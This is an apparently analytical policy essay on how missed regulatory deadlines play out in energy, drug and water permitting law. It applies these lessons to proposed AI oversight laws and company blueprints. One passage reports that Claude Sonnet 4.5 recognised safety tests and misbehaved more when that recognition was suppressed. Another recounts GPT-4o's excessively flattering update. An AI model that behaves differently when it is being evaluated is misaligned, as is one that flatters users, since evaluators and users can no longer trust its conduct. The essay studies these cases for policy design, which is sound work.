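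Electricity rates take effect after 60 days even when FERC has too few members to vote, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2018). Just before it lost its quorum in February 2017, FERC authorized its staff to let new rates take effect subject to refunds and later orders, so customers could get their money back if FERC later found a rate too high. The arrangement lasted until new members arrived that August. An AI regulator could similarly let its staff impose temporary conditions, but harm that a system does in the meantime can't be refunded.

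Delegation has legal limits. In late 2007 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which was about to lose two of its four members, delegated its powers to a group of three members. One of the three soon left, and the other two decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that two members had no power to decide those cases. An AI law should therefore specify which powers staff may use without a quorum.

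Staff may also be unable to pause a deadline until new members arrive. Under the Natural Gas Act, if FERC does not act within 30 days on a request to reconsider a decision, the person who made the request may treat it as denied and go to court. FERC routinely issued orders that gave it unlimited extra time. Arnold & Porter's *How Congress May Bail Out FERC on Tolling Orders* (2020) reports that the D.C. Circuit barred FERC from issuing such orders solely to prevent the automatic denial.

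### Shutdowns

When Congress fails to fund an agency, most of its staff generally have to stop work, except where lives or property are at risk. Lapses in funding closed much of the federal government for 43 days from October 1, 2025, almost half the length of a 90-day review. The shutdown affected deadlines differently from agency to agency.

The FTC and the Justice Department kept accepting merger notices, with fewer people to review them. The waiting periods kept running, so the companies did not have to wait longer. The FDA continued work it could pay for with fees it had already collected, but it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, so their review periods could not begin.

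The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the documents that companies file before selling shares to the public. By law these documents take effect after 20 days, but companies normally add a clause that postpones the date until the SEC is satisfied. In October, with most of its staff at home because of the government shutdown, the SEC told companies that they could leave out the clause. Navan, a business travel company, went public this way before the shutdown ended. Companies that left out the clause were still liable for false statements, which gave investors some protection, but their documents took effect automatically without the SEC's approval.

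A legislature can provide for closures in advance. Hawaii's permit law extends deadlines for disasters, emergencies and strikes that prevent an agency from doing its work, but doesn't mention a lapse in funding. EPA relied on its good-cause extension during an earlier shutdown. For AI, pausing the deadline would ensure that a system didn't go into use just because Congress had not passed a budget, but it would also make the developer wait for reasons unrelated to its system. A legislature could avoid part of this conflict by funding the panel separately or classifying its reviews as work that must continue.

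### A six-member AI panel

Suppose an AI law creates a six-member expert panel, requires four votes for any decision and clears a system automatically if the panel reaches no decision within 90 days. If all six members can vote, three can clear the system by voting against every proposed finding, abstaining or staying away. Each vacancy or conflict of interest reduces the number needed by one. When only four members can vote, one can clear the system against the wishes of the other three.

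Conflicts of interest would probably be common, because many people qualified to judge advanced AI have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Excluding them protects the panel from bias but makes a decision harder to reach, as at Keahole. A president who wanted systems released under this law could also leave seats empty. President Trump dismissed a member of the NLRB in January 2025, and the board lacked a quorum for most of that year.

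If the law instead kept the system on hold until the panel decided, the same three members could stop its release indefinitely. The default determines which minority has this power, and an even-numbered panel only makes the power easier to use. A full panel of five that needs three votes to decide cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but one absence makes a 2–2 split possible.

The threat of a default can also change the decision. Members who want strict conditions on a system may accept weak ones, as the opponent on Kauai did, because the alternative is no conditions. The record would then show a 4–2 vote to approve, and readers could not tell from it that a majority had wanted stricter conditions.

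Counting any vote as a decision, even one that falls short of four, would not solve the problem. Rosen points out that members could still stay away to defeat an application if a failed vote counts as a denial, or to get it approved if a failed vote counts as inaction. Requiring every member to publish reasons, as FERC's commissioners now must after a tie, would at least show who had refused to decide. It would also give a court something to review, if the law allowed review and the members could explain themselves without revealing the developer's secrets.

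## How regulators and applicants behave under a deadline

Anyone who dislikes a default has a reason to act before it takes effect. Officials can hurry, postpone the deadline or refuse the application. Applicants can influence how much officials learn before the deadline. Researchers have measured hurrying most closely in the FDA's drug reviews. Much of the evidence about the other tactics comes from lawsuits over dams and pipelines.

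### Drug approvals just before the deadline

Since 1962, a new drug has not gone on sale just because FDA was late, but since 1992 the agency has had a financial reason to decide on time. Under a law passed that year, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews, and FDA promises to decide nine applications in ten by the deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The deadline for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, is six months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that no law required FDA to meet these deadlines. But if it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding.

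Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) predicted in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that drug approvals would bunch just before the deadline, and that the hurried ones would turn out worse. Everyone can see at once that a decision is late, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear, so officials have reason to rush as the deadline nears. Once a drug is late, it no longer counts toward the target, and they have less reason to hurry.

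Approvals bunched around the deadline. The researchers followed 1,034 new drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, month by month, how likely FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and moved to month 10 under the 10-month one, a shift that is hard to explain except by the change in deadline.

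There is much more dispute about whether the hurried approvals were worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published an earlier study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest that FDA puts on a label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

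FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, added that FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that FDA's own records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

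Those percentages work out to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so a few misclassified warnings could matter a lot. The 88 drugs were only 28 percent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority." The two sides seem to have disagreed about which approvals came close to a deadline as well as which drugs proved unsafe.

The 2012 study looked at the safety of 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease treated, the company's experience and other differences. Drugs that FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Carpenter and his coauthors suspected that FDA skimped on the last stage of its reviews, when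 it settles the label and its warnings. FDA staff had raised the same concern with government inspectors in 2003.

However, the drugs that FDA approves just before a deadline aren't a random sample. A drug that raises hard safety questions may take reviewers until the deadline, and it might have caused safety problems even after a longer review. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study omitted obvious confounding factors and contained clear data errors. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link between approval near the deadline and later safety problems.

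Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, also found no link among 219 drugs in an internal FDA database. Only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had responded to the original study, worked on both papers.

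Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadlines that no law sets, such as the end of the year. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. The December drugs didn't appear harder to judge, which supports the view that hurrying makes reviews worse. But the study did not test statutory deadlines, and popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. Cohen, Gurun and Li also concede that if regulators are usually too cautious, some hurried approvals may do more good than harm.

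Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies since 1990 of how factors besides trial evidence affect FDA approvals. Carpenter led five of them, and most of the 15 measured speed rather than quality. The studies of speed disagree. One concluded that reviews became faster mainly because FDA hired more people, while another found that the fee system cut review times by 34 percent beyond what extra resources could explain. Deadlines clearly change when officials decide, but the evidence that they make the decisions worse is only suggestive.

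An AI regulator would probably bunch its decisions near the deadline too. It might leave the conditions on a system's use until last, as FDA did with drug labels. If a review took as long as METR's study of Anthropic, the regulator would have only a few days of a 90-day period left to write limits on internal use and arrange outside monitoring. Mistakes might also be harder to discover than at FDA, which receives reports of side effects from doctors and patients. If an AI system causes trouble inside the company that built it, the regulator may have to rely on the company to report it.

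### Stopping the clock

An official who can't decide in time can try to postpone the deadline, as Frances Kelsey did by repeatedly declaring the thalidomide application incomplete. Whether this works depends on when the review period begins under the statute.

Under the Clean Water Act, a dam or pipeline that needs a federal license may also need the state to certify that it will meet water quality standards. The state has at most a year "after receipt" of the request to act. If it doesn't, the law waives the requirement, and the federal agency can license the project without the state's agreement. New York argued that its year began only when it considered a pipeline company's application complete. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected this argument because it would let a state delay its deadline indefinitely by asking for more information.

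Officials and developers could argue endlessly about whether an AI system's file was complete, because evaluators often learn which test they need next from the result of the last one. Some models can also recognize a test. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. A regulator with a reassuring result could therefore keep asking for another test in case the model had recognized the last one, and these requests could postpone the decision indefinitely even if each was reasonable.

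Agencies also ask applicants to agree to a delay. Companies planning a merger, for example, often sign timing agreements, promising to wait for some time after the law would let them complete the deal. An applicant has good reason to agree if the likely alternative is a refusal or a lawsuit. It may also agree because the delay suits it, as happened on the Klamath River.

### The Klamath dams

The power company PacifiCorp ran dams on the Klamath River, in Oregon and California, under a federal license that expired in 2006. FERC let it keep running them on annual licenses while it applied for a new one. The old dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and updating them was probably not worth the cost. In 2010 PacifiCorp signed an agreement with both states, several Native American tribes, farmers, conservation groups and others. The parties aimed to take dams out of service by 2020.

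The agreement also required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests for water certificates as often as necessary, so that the states would never reach the one-year limit. Every year the company sent a one-page letter that withdrew a request and resubmitted the same one.

The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed. In 2012 it asked FERC to rule that the states had lost their power over the license. FERC called the delay "regrettable" but refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request that restarted the one-year deadline. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019). PacifiCorp had never meant to submit anything new, and Judge Sentelle held that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" counted as a failure to act. California and Oregon had therefore waived their right to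 certify the project.

FERC had warned that such a ruling might achieve nothing, because removing the dams would also require state certificates. Sentelle answered that the ruling would at least bring the tribe and FERC back into negotiations. Crews finished removing four of the dams in 2024.

The arrangement lasted so long because the parties who had to consent lost little by it. PacifiCorp could keep running its dams, and the states did not have to decide. An AI developer would be just as willing to extend a review if it could use its system in the meantime. People outside the company would bear the risk, as the tribe downstream did, but the extension would not require their consent. If the law barred the developer from using the system during the review, it would want a quick decision, but it might still agree to a delay if the regulator hinted that it would otherwise refuse approval.

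Sentelle declined to say how different a second request must be to count as a new one. That would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer could withdraw its system on day 89 and return a week later with a version it had really changed, whereas PacifiCorp resubmitted the same papers.

### Refusing to be safe

An agency can meet any deadline by denying the request. In the D.C. Circuit's *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), two California irrigation districts needed water certificates for their hydropower projects. The state board denied their requests after 363 days. The districts resubmitted the requests without substantive changes, and the board denied them again after 364 days. Both denials were "without prejudice," meaning the districts could apply again, and the board said it had not judged the technical merits.

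The districts argued that a refusal on such grounds was a failure to act. The court disagreed because even a denial without prejudice stopped FERC from issuing the licenses. It also distinguished the Klamath case because PacifiCorp's requests there had been complete for more than a decade, while the districts had not begun an environmental review they were responsible for.

Regulators may also refuse applicants for lacking something they can't supply. In 2022 Maine denied a hydropower company's request without prejudice. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the state was waiting for several documents, including a federal agency's salmon study and an environmental statement from FERC. States, including California, have both denied requests and asked applicants to resubmit them to gain time, according to Mondaq's *EPA proposes limitations to states clean water act section 401 permitting power*.

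Drug reviewers have a similar option. Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their sample partly because rejection involves different incentives for officials. A rejection just before the deadline often only sends the work back to the company, with much less risk to FDA's reputation. Yet Cohen and colleagues believe that hurried drug regulators lean toward approval, because the public compares agencies by how many drugs they approve and patient groups campaign for new ones. Which way regulators err seems to depend on what they get credit for. An AI regulator would probably get little credit for the number of systems it cleared and a lot of blame for a disaster, so refusal would usually look safer unless politicians were pressing for releases.

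This would weaken any law that treated silence as approval. A regulator worried about a system could deny the application on day 89 for lack of evidence and invite the developer to reapply. The developer would be no better off than under an automatic restriction, and might be worse off, because customers and investors would see a refusal on its record.

Secrecy would make such a refusal easier to justify. METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. A regulator that likewise couldn't publish its best reasons for clearing a system might find it simpler to say it hadn't seen enough evidence.

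### How applicants use the clock

The village of Morrisville, Vermont, asked for more time and later argued that the state had taken too long. It applied for a water certificate for its hydroelectric project in January 2014. Vermont wanted stricter conditions than the village had planned, and the two sides spent months negotiating and collecting data. The village withdrew and resubmitted the application in November 2014 and again in September 2015. Vermont issued a certificate with conditions less than a year after the second resubmission. The village fought the conditions in state court, lost, and then argued that Vermont had forfeited its power to impose any conditions by allowing the resubmissions.

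In the D.C. Circuit's *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), Judge Edwards rejected the village's argument because the village had withdrawn its requests to give itself more time to negotiate. The village said the first withdrawal was the state's idea and had internal correspondence about a suggestion from state officials. Courts and FERC have mostly decided such disputes by asking who wanted the delay, which may be hard to establish years later.

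| Dispute | How the year ran out | Did the state keep its power? |
|---|---|---|
| Klamath dams (D.C. Circuit, 2019) | The company and the states agreed on yearly resubmissions | No |
| Placer County, California (FERC, 2019) | Over five years, the state explicitly asked for resubmissions | No |
| New York (Second Circuit, 2021) | The state asked the applicant to agree to a different date of receipt | No |
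| Turlock, California (D.C. Circuit, 2022) | The state denied the requests without prejudice | Yes |
| Morrisville, Vermont (D.C. Circuit, 2025) | The village withdrew its requests to gain time | Yes |

In another California case, FERC found that the state had coordinated resubmissions with an irrigation district and had therefore lost its power to decide. The Ninth Circuit threw out that finding for lack of evidence (D.C. Circuit, 2025). If an AI regulator and a developer talked every week during a review, they would leave a similarly confusing record.

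An applicant that is content to wait can benefit from submitting an incomplete file. Edwards pointed out that the owner of an existing dam can keep operating on annual licenses, so it may prefer to put off stricter standards indefinitely. A developer already using its system internally would have the same reason to answer questions slowly. If a missed deadline cleared the system, the developer might instead hope that officials would run out of time before they understood what was missing.

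A very large file can have the same effect, because the deadline is usually the same regardless of the file's length. A new drug application may exceed 100,000 pages. FDA requires much of this material, so the length doesn't show that drug companies are trying to overwhelm reviewers. But an AI developer could hand over millions of pages of test logs with almost no effort. It could also withhold the few internal experiments that mattered, or disclose them in the last week before the deadline. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, but with a less willing company, evaluators might not know which experiments to ask about.

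Many filings at once can overwhelm a regulator even if nobody planned it. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission gave cities 60 or 90 days to decide on small wireless antennas. It applied the same deadline to a batch of applications as to a single one, but let a city argue in exceptional cases that a batch had overloaded it. There is less evidence that applicants time their filings on purpose. Cohen and colleagues looked for drug companies that filed in particular months to get a hurried December review, and found none. A few AI developers might still file together because they release competing systems at about the same time. CAISI has a small budget, and could have no realistic chance of finishing its reviews if it received a handful of notices in one month.

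Applicants also change their products during a review. Morrisville sent Vermont a new proposal a week before it first withdrew its request. When a drug company makes a major addition to its application, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months.

AI developers would constantly have honest reasons to replace a system during its review. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, so a 90-day review of GPT-5 starting at its release would have ended around the time GPT-5.1 came out. A regulator that insisted on finishing its review of the original version might issue a careful decision about a system the developer no longer planned to use.

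If every change to a system restarted the clock, a regulator could avoid a default by waiting for the next update, and a developer that wanted delay could keep making small changes. But a developer could also exploit a clock that never restarted, by submitting a mild early version and adding the worrying abilities after the decision. It would also be hard to judge which changes are large enough to matter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The update had no new name, and OpenAI had released it despite running its own tests beforehand.

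## What AI laws and proposals say about a late decision

At least two AI laws or proposals specify what happens if the regulator is late, and both let the developer go ahead. One is the European Union's AI Act, in a clause on real-world testing, and the other is OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Elsewhere, the result depends mostly on whether officials must approve a system before its release or must object to stop it. Delay keeps the system off the market in the first case and lets it through in the second. One Senate bill would have had both effects, at different stages of the same review.

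### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids waiting for a decision by presuming that a general-purpose model is over the line if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Nobody has to measure the model's capabilities first. The line, set out in Article 51, is "systemic risk," which roughly means being as capable as the most advanced models. Article 55 puts extra duties on the developers of models that cross it.

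Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer the developer's arguments, and it doesn't suspend the developer's duties in the meantime. The natural reading is that the duties apply until the Commission accepts the arguments. The developer must therefore test the model for systemic risks, reduce any it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But it can keep selling the model while it waits, so a slow answer harms it much less than a hold would.

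For models below the threshold, the default is reversed, and the extra duties don't apply until the Commission adds the model to the list. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and again it has no deadline. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the Commission's delay would help the developer.

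A developer that objects to being added can ask the Commission to reassess its model, but only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission "may" do so, which means it can also decline.

Like the 1984 waste bans, the presumption can work without a decision because the regulated party can measure what triggers it. A developer can count training operations, as a landfill owner can measure lead. But the count is a poor measure of the capability that worries people, and it gets worse as training methods improve. The Commission can change the threshold, but only if someone notices that it needs changing.

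### Tacit approval after 30 days

Article 60 of the EU AI Act applies when a company wants to test a high-risk system on real people before selling it, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company must send a test plan to a national authority and wait for approval. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the plan and the test are treated as approved. In countries whose own law doesn't provide for tacit approval, the company must keep waiting.

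The Act limits the damage that a mistaken approval could do. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, for up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or ignore what the system recommends. Authorities can inspect a test without warning and stop it. These conditions apply even if the authority has not reviewed the test plan, because they are in the Act itself.

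The 30-day deadline in Article 60 is for an "answer," a broader word than "decision," so an authority could arguably meet it without deciding by writing back on day 29 to ask for more data. The Act doesn't specify whether a new 30 days would then begin.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone many duties for high-risk systems and allow real-world tests of more kinds of products. It kept both the 30-day approval and the presumption based on computing power.

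Article 60 is a weak precedent for a capability line. The Act classifies these systems as high-risk because of how people use them. The tests it allows are also temporary and reversible, whereas releasing a model that can help someone make a weapon is permanent.

### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. Khan's (2026) critique of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that CAISI would have to evaluate the most advanced models before their release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it didn't finish by its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

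This is automatic clearance. Unusually, the developer could release its model even if CAISI finished on time and reported alarming results, so missing the deadline would not reduce the government's power over the release. But the public would lose the evaluation, which could matter later because the blueprint also calls for developers to be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. A developer that released a model after a bad report would have trouble defending that decision in court. If CAISI ran out of time, the court would have no such report, so a developer expecting bad results might welcome the delay.

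OpenAI wants a law that reduces severe risks without putting unnecessary barriers in front of startups and researchers. A deadline fits that aim because, without one, an understaffed evaluator could stop a release just by being slow. OpenAI also insists in the blueprint that governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately settle the rules. That seems hard to reconcile with an evaluator that can't refuse a model, though OpenAI could answer that Congress would have made the rule and that liability would limit the remaining risk.

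Khan objects that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every release. Liability might not fill the gap, because the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk," although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term.

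More money for CAISI would solve only part of this. There is no agreed way to measure whether AI is improving itself or escaping human control, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident companies must report. If methods for testing AI took as long, CAISI could miss every deadline in the meantime, or meet them with evaluations that meant little.

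The blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal system could function, neither set of rules would operate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't have an official decide whether a model may go on sale, so no such decision can be late. Its duties are modest, but keeping them would be better than replacing them with a federal evaluator that decides late.

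### Anthropic's two answers

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one too, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail the tests.

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the aviation agency has certified the design. An AI law that faithfully copied that system would keep a model on hold until testing was finished, however long that took. But if the government may block only models that fail, it probably couldn't block one that is still being tested. The power to reverse a deployment is useful in either case, because it lets officials act on a finding that arrives late.

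In October Politico published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

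Under a law like that, the developer benefits from the time Commerce spends preparing its case and the time the court takes to hear it. Merger law also makes the government go to court, but it gives the agencies a waiting period first. Hashim mentions no comparable waiting period in Anthropic's draft.

Critics attacked nearly every part of it:

- Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but was not told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
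- The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than it is now.
- Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete on offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules.

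Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and ways of handling automated AI research.

Hashim and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both read Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that fears the government will use its powers against it in particular. That likely motive has some merit, because a judge is harder for a White House to pressure than an official at Commerce. But a law can protect developers from arbitrary bans by letting them appeal to a judge afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft required the government to win in court before it could stop anything.

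### A 90-day review without a hold

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Senate bill 5616) would have let an official ban a model directly. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in December 2024, and it expired with that Congress two weeks later. The bill included a deadline for a decision about a model.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, run by an under secretary. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking. Under section 8(d), anyone who wanted to deploy such a model had to run a test designed by the office and send it written notice of the results. The under secretary "may" then review the model, the bill said, and any review had to be finished within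 90 days.

Section 8(d) does not require the developer to wait for the result, and Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model only if the under secretary has already prohibited it. A developer could therefore have sent its notice and released the model the same day. Its position on day 91 would have been the same as on day 1, because there was no hold to expire or continue.

The sponsors probably expected developers to wait, since they called the process "pre-deployment review." Section 8(e) let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation, which could have included a waiting period. Without such a regulation, a court would have hesitated to infer a waiting period from that heading, especially because deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison.

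The bill defined deployment as giving people access to the model outside the developer's custody, so the developer could have used the model for its own research before, during and after the review, whatever the review found.

The under secretary could still have banned a model after missing the bill's 90-day review deadline. Missing a deadline rarely ends an agency's power to act unless the law attaches that consequence, and the bill did not attach it to the 90 days. Missing the bill's five-day notice deadline, however, might have ended the power to ban. The under secretary could prohibit a model only "if" they found that it posed insufficiently mitigated risks and told the developer within five days of completing the review. A ban on day 200 was therefore possible if the review finished late. But an under secretary who finished on day 60 and wrote to the developer on day 66 might have lost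 the power to ban the model, because the bill made prompt notice a condition of using it.

By then the model might also have been public for months. The bill's prohibition covered deployment, and the bill did not mention recalling a model. The Attorney General could have asked a court for "appropriate relief," which might have included an order to shut off customers' access. Such an order would have achieved little if the developer had published the weights.

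A missed deadline would have favored the developer in the first review, but the office once it had banned a model. The developer of a banned model could request a second review, which the under secretary again had to carry out within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days too. The bill set no consequence if either official was late, but the ban would have stayed in force.

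The time limit for the second review began when the office received the request, but the limit for the first began only on the office's "acceptance" of the notice. The bill did not limit how long acceptance could take or list reasons for refusing it. The office could therefore have avoided missing its deadline by accepting notices slowly, though it would have had little reason to, because the developer was free to release the model in the meantime.

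Late rules would have caused more trouble than late reviews. The office had one year to design the test that developers had to run. If it missed that deadline, section 8(d) would have required a test that did not exist. Either nobody could have lawfully deployed a covered model, on pain of fines of up to $1 million a day, or the duty to test would not have applied until the test was ready. The second reading is better, because the bill tied the duty to regulations that the office had yet to write. But a developer who relied on that reading would have risked the fines if it was wrong.

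The U.S. Senate bill authorized $50 million for the office, five times what CAISI now gets in a year, and required eight agencies to lend it staff. It also required yearly reports to Congress on the number and outcomes of the office's reviews, but not on how many were late.

### FRONTIER's 180-day rules

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text would give a new under secretary 180 days from enactment to write three main sets of rules, covering what developers' safety frameworks must contain, how private assessors get a license, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to count (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

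These are deadlines for making rules, and the under secretary would probably miss them. The bill requires the usual procedure of publishing a proposal and taking comments, which normally takes much longer than 180 days.

A delay would do little harm to the rules on frameworks. Large developers must publish a framework a year after enactment or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. This duty applies even if the regulations haven't been issued, and the bill lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. The under secretary could be six months late with the regulations before the delay affected developers, and after that the list in the bill would serve as a fallback rule. The publication deadline also applies to the first yearly audit of whether a developer follows its framework.

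The rules on assessors have no such substitute. The bill defines an assessment as a review by a licensed organization, and the organization needs a license under the regulations that might be late. Assessments are for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Until the rules appeared, these companies could hire consultants, but nobody could carry out an assessment as the bill defines it. The bill's strictest oversight would therefore start after its other oversight, even though it covers the companies that need it most.

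If the rules on changes were late, developers would have to rely on the bill's definition alone. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, if the change warrants reassessing catastrophic risk. Publishing weights is easy to recognize, but it would be harder to tell whether the definition covers an update that alters a model's behavior under the same name, as an OpenAI update to GPT-4o did in 2025.

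The U.S. House of Representatives text also contains a default for late reviews. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary must review that threshold every two years but can only raise it. As computers get cheaper, more models will pass the threshold, so a late review would leave too many models covered. This errs on the side of caution for large models, but the under secretary could not use this power to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

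Trahan has since proposed a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have displaced laws such as SB 53. That change would reduce the harm from late federal rules, because a state with stricter rules could keep enforcing them.

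### Approval before release, or a power to object

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Unless another clause provides otherwise, a late decision under such a system keeps the model off the market, as late decisions have done with new chemicals since 2016.

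MONITOR, like FRONTIER, relies on independent organizations to test models. That could create a second source of delay, since a regulator can hardly approve a model before the testers have reported. If few organizations were qualified, developers might have to wait for a tester, and a statutory deadline for the regulator alone would not shorten that wait.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of their draft SAFE AI Act on December 2. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them externally or internally. Senate bill 5616 did not cover internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

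A power to block normally has no effect until somebody uses it. If the evaluators had not finished and the Secretary had not acted, what the developer could do would depend on whether the law required it to wait for the results or only to give the testers access. Senate bill 5616 does not specify which, though a few words might be enough to do so.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. But these limits would not apply until CAISI set them, and if it missed a chance to set one, it would look as if CAISI had decided that none was needed.

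Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months would bring roughly as much progress as 34 months used to. But CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and duties that began before those standards existed would raise the same difficulty as the missing test in Senate bill 5616.

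The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. During the first 18 months, developers could therefore release models unless the Secretary intervened. Because the Secretary would have no deadline for intervening, a decision could never be late, and the public would have no date on which to ask why the Secretary had not acted.

### Bans on self-improving AI

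Other proposals start with a ban, so official delay prolongs it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. This is close to the hard hammer in the 1984 waste law, except that the waste law gave companies years of warning before its bans began.

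A ban of this kind needs a clear definition from its first day. AI already writes code and runs experiments at the companies that build it, so almost every advanced model helps improve its successors to some extent. If Congress left the definition to the officials who also had to write the safeguards, developers could face prison under the ban before those officials had defined what it covers.

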